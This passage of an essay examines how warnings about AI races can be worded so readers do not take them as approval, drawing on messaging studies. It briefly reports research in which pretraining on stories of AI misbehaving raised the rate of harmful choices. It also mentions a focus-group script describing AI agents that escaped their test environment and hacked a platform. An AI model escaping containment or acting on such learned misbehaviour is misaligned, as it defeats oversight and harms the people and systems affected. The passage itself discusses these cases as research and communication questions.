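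Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers teach them to be helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples made it 9% of the time. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But the harm persisted when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

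If the effect holds in larger models, preventing it would not require authors to stop writing warnings. Many of the helpful documents still described the danger, because they showed an AI system considering a harmful action and then deciding against it. Developers can also add such documents late. Models that got them only in the last 1% of pretraining made the bad choice 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models that had them throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points.

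## Which ways of writing a warning keep it from being read as approval?

Developers can offset frightening stories about AI by adding better examples to a model's training text, but an author who warns human readers can change only the warning. The right changes depend on whether readers think the author approves of what the warning predicts, come to see it as morally acceptable themselves, or draw a practical conclusion from it. Few experiments have tested these changes on warnings about AI, so much of the evidence comes from messages about other topics, such as electricity and vaccines.

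### Saying what the author thinks

A bare disclaimer, such as "this is not a recommendation", directly denies that the author approves. But it is easy to miss, an insincere author could write it just as easily, and readers still have to guess what the author does favour. It is probably better to put the prediction, the disapproval and the reason in one sentence, such as "We expect a race, and we think it would be a disaster because nobody would stop to fix a dangerous system". Readers can check the reason against the rest of the text, and anyone quoting the sentence has to cut it in half to remove the disapproval. This advice is plausible rather than established, because the closest experiment measured people's behaviour, not their beliefs about an author.

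Schultz, Nolan and colleagues left messages on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California (*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, 2007). Each message gave the household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving power. Half the households also got a hand-drawn face, which smiled if they had used less than average and frowned if more. The table shows average daily use in kilowatt-hours before the message and in the week after it.

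| Earlier use | Message | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Thrifty households used more electricity after learning what their neighbours used, but hardly any more if the message also included a smiley face. Every household got some message, so part of the increase may just be unusually low use returning to normal. Comparing the thrifty households that got a smiley face with those that didn't avoids this problem. The gap between them was 0.65 kilowatt-hours in the first week, which could easily be chance, and 0.88 over the next three weeks, which is harder to explain that way.

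There is fair evidence that showing approval or disapproval can stop people from copying what others do, and the results from the Petrified Forest signs support this. It is less clear that this would work on governments. The faces were a judgment of the household's own conduct, and a ministry may not care what a forecaster thinks of its conduct.

Authors can also put the forecast and the recommendation in separate documents, as the AI Futures Project did with *AI 2027* and Plan A. Reporters correctly described Plan A as advocacy, but nobody has compared this approach with putting both in one document. *AI 2027* had circulated for more than a year before Plan A appeared. Publishing both on the same day, with each referring to the other, would avoid such a gap.

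### Words and explanations

Replacing words such as "favours" and "selfish" with their definitions makes a claim clearer, but it may not change many readers' opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used human terms for the systems, such as "how they think", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to nearly all the opinions the researchers measured, such as whether AI is good for society.

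After reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI, another 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that content may matter more than style. However, they didn't test words like "favours" and "wins", or ask what readers thought the authors wanted, so new wording could still make readers less likely to think the authors approve of what they predict.

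Moral acceptance may depend more on how the author explains the race. People approve slightly less of a custom when told that it arose from historical accidents than when told that it follows from the nature of the thing. An author could therefore write that governments race because they can't see into each other's data centres, instead of writing that they are hungry for power. Inspections could let governments see more, whereas a hunger for power sounds permanent. No study has tested this on an AI race, and an author who believes that states will always compete for power shouldn't pretend otherwise.

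Many readers already think AI is coming whatever anyone does. A survey by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) found that very few Americans thought AI would never reach expert level, and that half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from narratives of "inevitable harms". The institute drew on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people, but it tested metaphors, values and other ways of presenting AI in general, so its findings are only indirect evidence about the word "inevitable".

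### Giving readers something to decide

"The President will decide in 2028 whether to fund it" shows officials where they could choose differently and voters whom to press, while "The technology will arrive by 2030" leaves out everyone who could decide otherwise. *AI 2027* does this well with its committee vote. Naming the decision plausibly makes readers less likely to jump from the forecast to a conclusion about what to do, but this too is untested. Writers who don't know who will decide should say so, because an invented date or office makes a forecast look more certain than it is.

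A forecast can also be conditional on policy. Suppose a race has an 80% chance of happening without an agreement that both sides can check, and a 35% chance with one. If such an agreement is 20% likely, the overall chance of a race is 71%. That figure is correct, but readers can't tell from it that an agreement would more than halve the danger. Giving the 80% and 35% figures is more informative, whether or not it persuades anyone.

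A warning that describes both a future in which society acts and one in which it doesn't may well not persuade anyone. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a test of such climate messages on 1,654 people. The messages had no detectable effect on the behaviour the researchers had planned to measure. In an exploratory analysis, one version had a small negative direct association with support for climate policy.

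Authors can also explain what would work. Psychologists have studied this in fear appeals, messages meant to scare people into avoiding a danger. Such a message may include evidence that the recommended action works (response efficacy), assurance that the reader can do it (self-efficacy), or both. A leaflet on tetanus, for example, might explain that the vaccine prevents the disease, or that getting vaccinated is easy.

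*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants. Fear appeals changed people's intentions and behaviour by 0.35 standard deviations when they included evidence that the recommended action works, and by 0.18 without it. Assuring people that they could take the action made no clear difference (0.29 with the assurance and 0.31 without). For an official who fears a rival's AI project, the equivalent of evidence that the action works would be an account of how inspectors would catch a rival that cheated, rather than encouragement to be brave.

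But about 80% of the messages were about health, and the 11 comparisons on the environment or society had an average effect of only 0.06. Unlike getting a vaccine, stopping an arms race takes more than one person. Most of the evidence also comes from comparing different studies, whose messages differed in other ways too. Still, this evidence is a better basis for advice than the evidence for most of the other remedies.

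### Tests of messages about AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the most relevant experiment in 2019, as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told everyone that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

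- One argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- One warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and working hard to cooperate with China even if America had to give up some advantages. Only the article that quoted Musk made a clear difference, reducing agreement with investing more by 27%. Its readers were also more likely to see the two policies as alternatives, while most other participants saw little conflict between them.

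This is some evidence that authors should spell out the harm a race would do, because readers may otherwise support both racing and cooperating. But the article that quoted Hawking also mentioned catastrophic war and had little effect, so the result may be partly due to the rest of the wording, or to chance. And since even the control group read that a race was beginning, the experiment can't show whether that news makes people more eager to race.

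Recent polls fit the idea that people respond differently when a question mentions a downside. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the question mentioned no downside. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters who had to choose preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. The polls also differ in their dates and samples, so mentioning a downside may explain only part of the difference.

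Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted to a script about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and people found catastrophic risks much more believable. Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script too, so the story may not account for all of the difference.

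Some conservative men in these groups worried that China would remain free to race if America regulated itself, much the same concern Vance had when he discussed a pause. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which would address that concern.

Other researchers have varied different parts of the message:

- **Theme.** Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about human extinction had the least.
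- **Date.** Zhang and Anil Menon gave some of 2,440 American adults a forecast that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, as UC Merced (2025) explains. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that nearer dates worried people slightly more but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.
- **Good or bad news.** Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that bad news about AI's effect on the environment raised support for regulation and good news lowered it. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the news hardly mattered.

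The environmental result is mildly reassuring, since people evidently took bad news as a reason to restrict AI. A warning about competition can more easily have the opposite effect, because a rival's progress can seem like a reason to develop AI faster.

Trippenbach and his co-authors are campaigners who want to build public demand for regulation, and warnings about jobs may well serve that aim better. But an author who worries about extinction and writes about jobs has given a different warning. Warnings about jobs can also have drawbacks. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that people who read that AI would replace workers trusted democratic institutions less, and were less willing to engage politically with AI, than people who read that it would create jobs.

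### What the remedies cost

An author who states values may look partisan. In a June 2026 survey, the Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. A forecaster who writes that America should give up its lead for the sake of safety will therefore please one party more than the other, and some readers may then discount the forecast. But John Kotcher and colleagues reported in 2017 that a fictional climate scientist kept about the same credibility when calling for action on climate change, except when calling for more nuclear power stations.

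Readers may ignore a forecast full of "might" and "could". A precise number is probably safer than a vague hedge. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that admitting uncertainty reduced trust only a little, and mostly when it was stated in words instead of numbers.

Softening a claim is a worse mistake. An author who believes that a company will lose most of its customers if it pauses alone would mislead readers by writing that "some companies may feel a degree of pressure." A government that relies on the softer version might ask each company to pause on its own, without expecting them all to refuse.

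### Are authors responsible for misreadings?

Some people think an author should describe the world as accurately as possible, and that readers are responsible for their own misreadings. Readers use forecasts to prepare. If they suspect that authors adjust their forecasts to avoid encouraging the wrong people, they can't tell whether a low estimate reflects the evidence. Authors are also poor at guessing how strangers will use their work.

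The opposing view is that people are normally responsible for effects of their actions that they could easily have foreseen, including the effects of publishing. Edward Wilson's critics held him to roughly this standard. AI forecasters would find it harder to claim that they were surprised, because politicians already use talk of a race to argue for moving faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race narrative is a political tool as well as a description, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should beat China by innovating faster and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

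Heather Douglas offers a way to accept much of both views. She argues that values should affect how much evidence scientists demand but may not replace evidence. By that standard, a forecaster who believes a race is 80% likely may not write 50% to calm people down. But the forecaster can still choose what to put first, which words to use and whether to mention that an agreement would change the odds, and it is fair to blame one who chooses carelessly.

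Careful wording isn't enough when even the most careful accurate version of a warning would do harm. If a true forecast would start a race that nobody had been planning, the author has to choose between publishing it, showing it privately to people who could prevent the race, and keeping quiet. This choice is hard because accuracy isn't an author's only duty.

### A paragraph rewritten

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that readers misunderstand:

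> The race to superintelligence is inevitable. Nations are driven to seek power, and whoever wins will dominate the century. Competition favours the bold, so any company that pauses will lose. By 2029 the optimal strategy will be to build as fast as possible. This is not a recommendation.

The same author, with the same fears, could have written:

> If the United States and China do not reach an agreement that each can check, we think there is an 80% chance that by 2029 they will be racing to build superintelligence. We think such a race would be a disaster, because neither side would stop long enough to make its AI safe. Whoever got there first could dominate the other, but only if they could control what they had built. Each government would fear falling behind, and for now neither can see what the other is building. A company that paused alone would probably lose its customers to less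 careful rivals. In 2028 both governments will decide whether to pay for the next generation of data centres. If inspectors could count the advanced chips in both countries by then, we would put the chance of a race at 35%. We explain how inspectors could count them in a separate proposal published today.

| Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Inevitable" | 80% without an agreement, 35% with inspections | Readers can see that a decision would change the odds |
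| "Driven to seek power" | Each fears falling behind and can't see what the other is building | Inspections could change this |
| "Whoever wins will dominate" | The leader could dominate only by keeping control of its AI | The author believes the claim, so it stays, with the condition it depends on |
| "Competition favours the bold" | A company that paused alone would probably lose customers | "Favours" and "bold" sound like praise, and "alone" leaves open what would happen if all paused |
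| "The optimal strategy" | Both governments will decide in 2028 | "Optimal" sounds like advice, while the new sentence names who decides and when |
| "This is not a recommendation" | A race would be a disaster, and why | Readers learn what the author thinks, right beside the forecast |
| No remedy | Inspectors count chips, with details in a separate proposal | An official has an alternative to consider |

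The new paragraph is about three times as long. The condition comes at the start because a hurried journalist may quote only the first sentence. The changes are honest only if the author believes them. An author who thinks inspections could never work would have to leave out the last two sentences, and the paragraph would then give an official little to weigh against the fear of falling behind.
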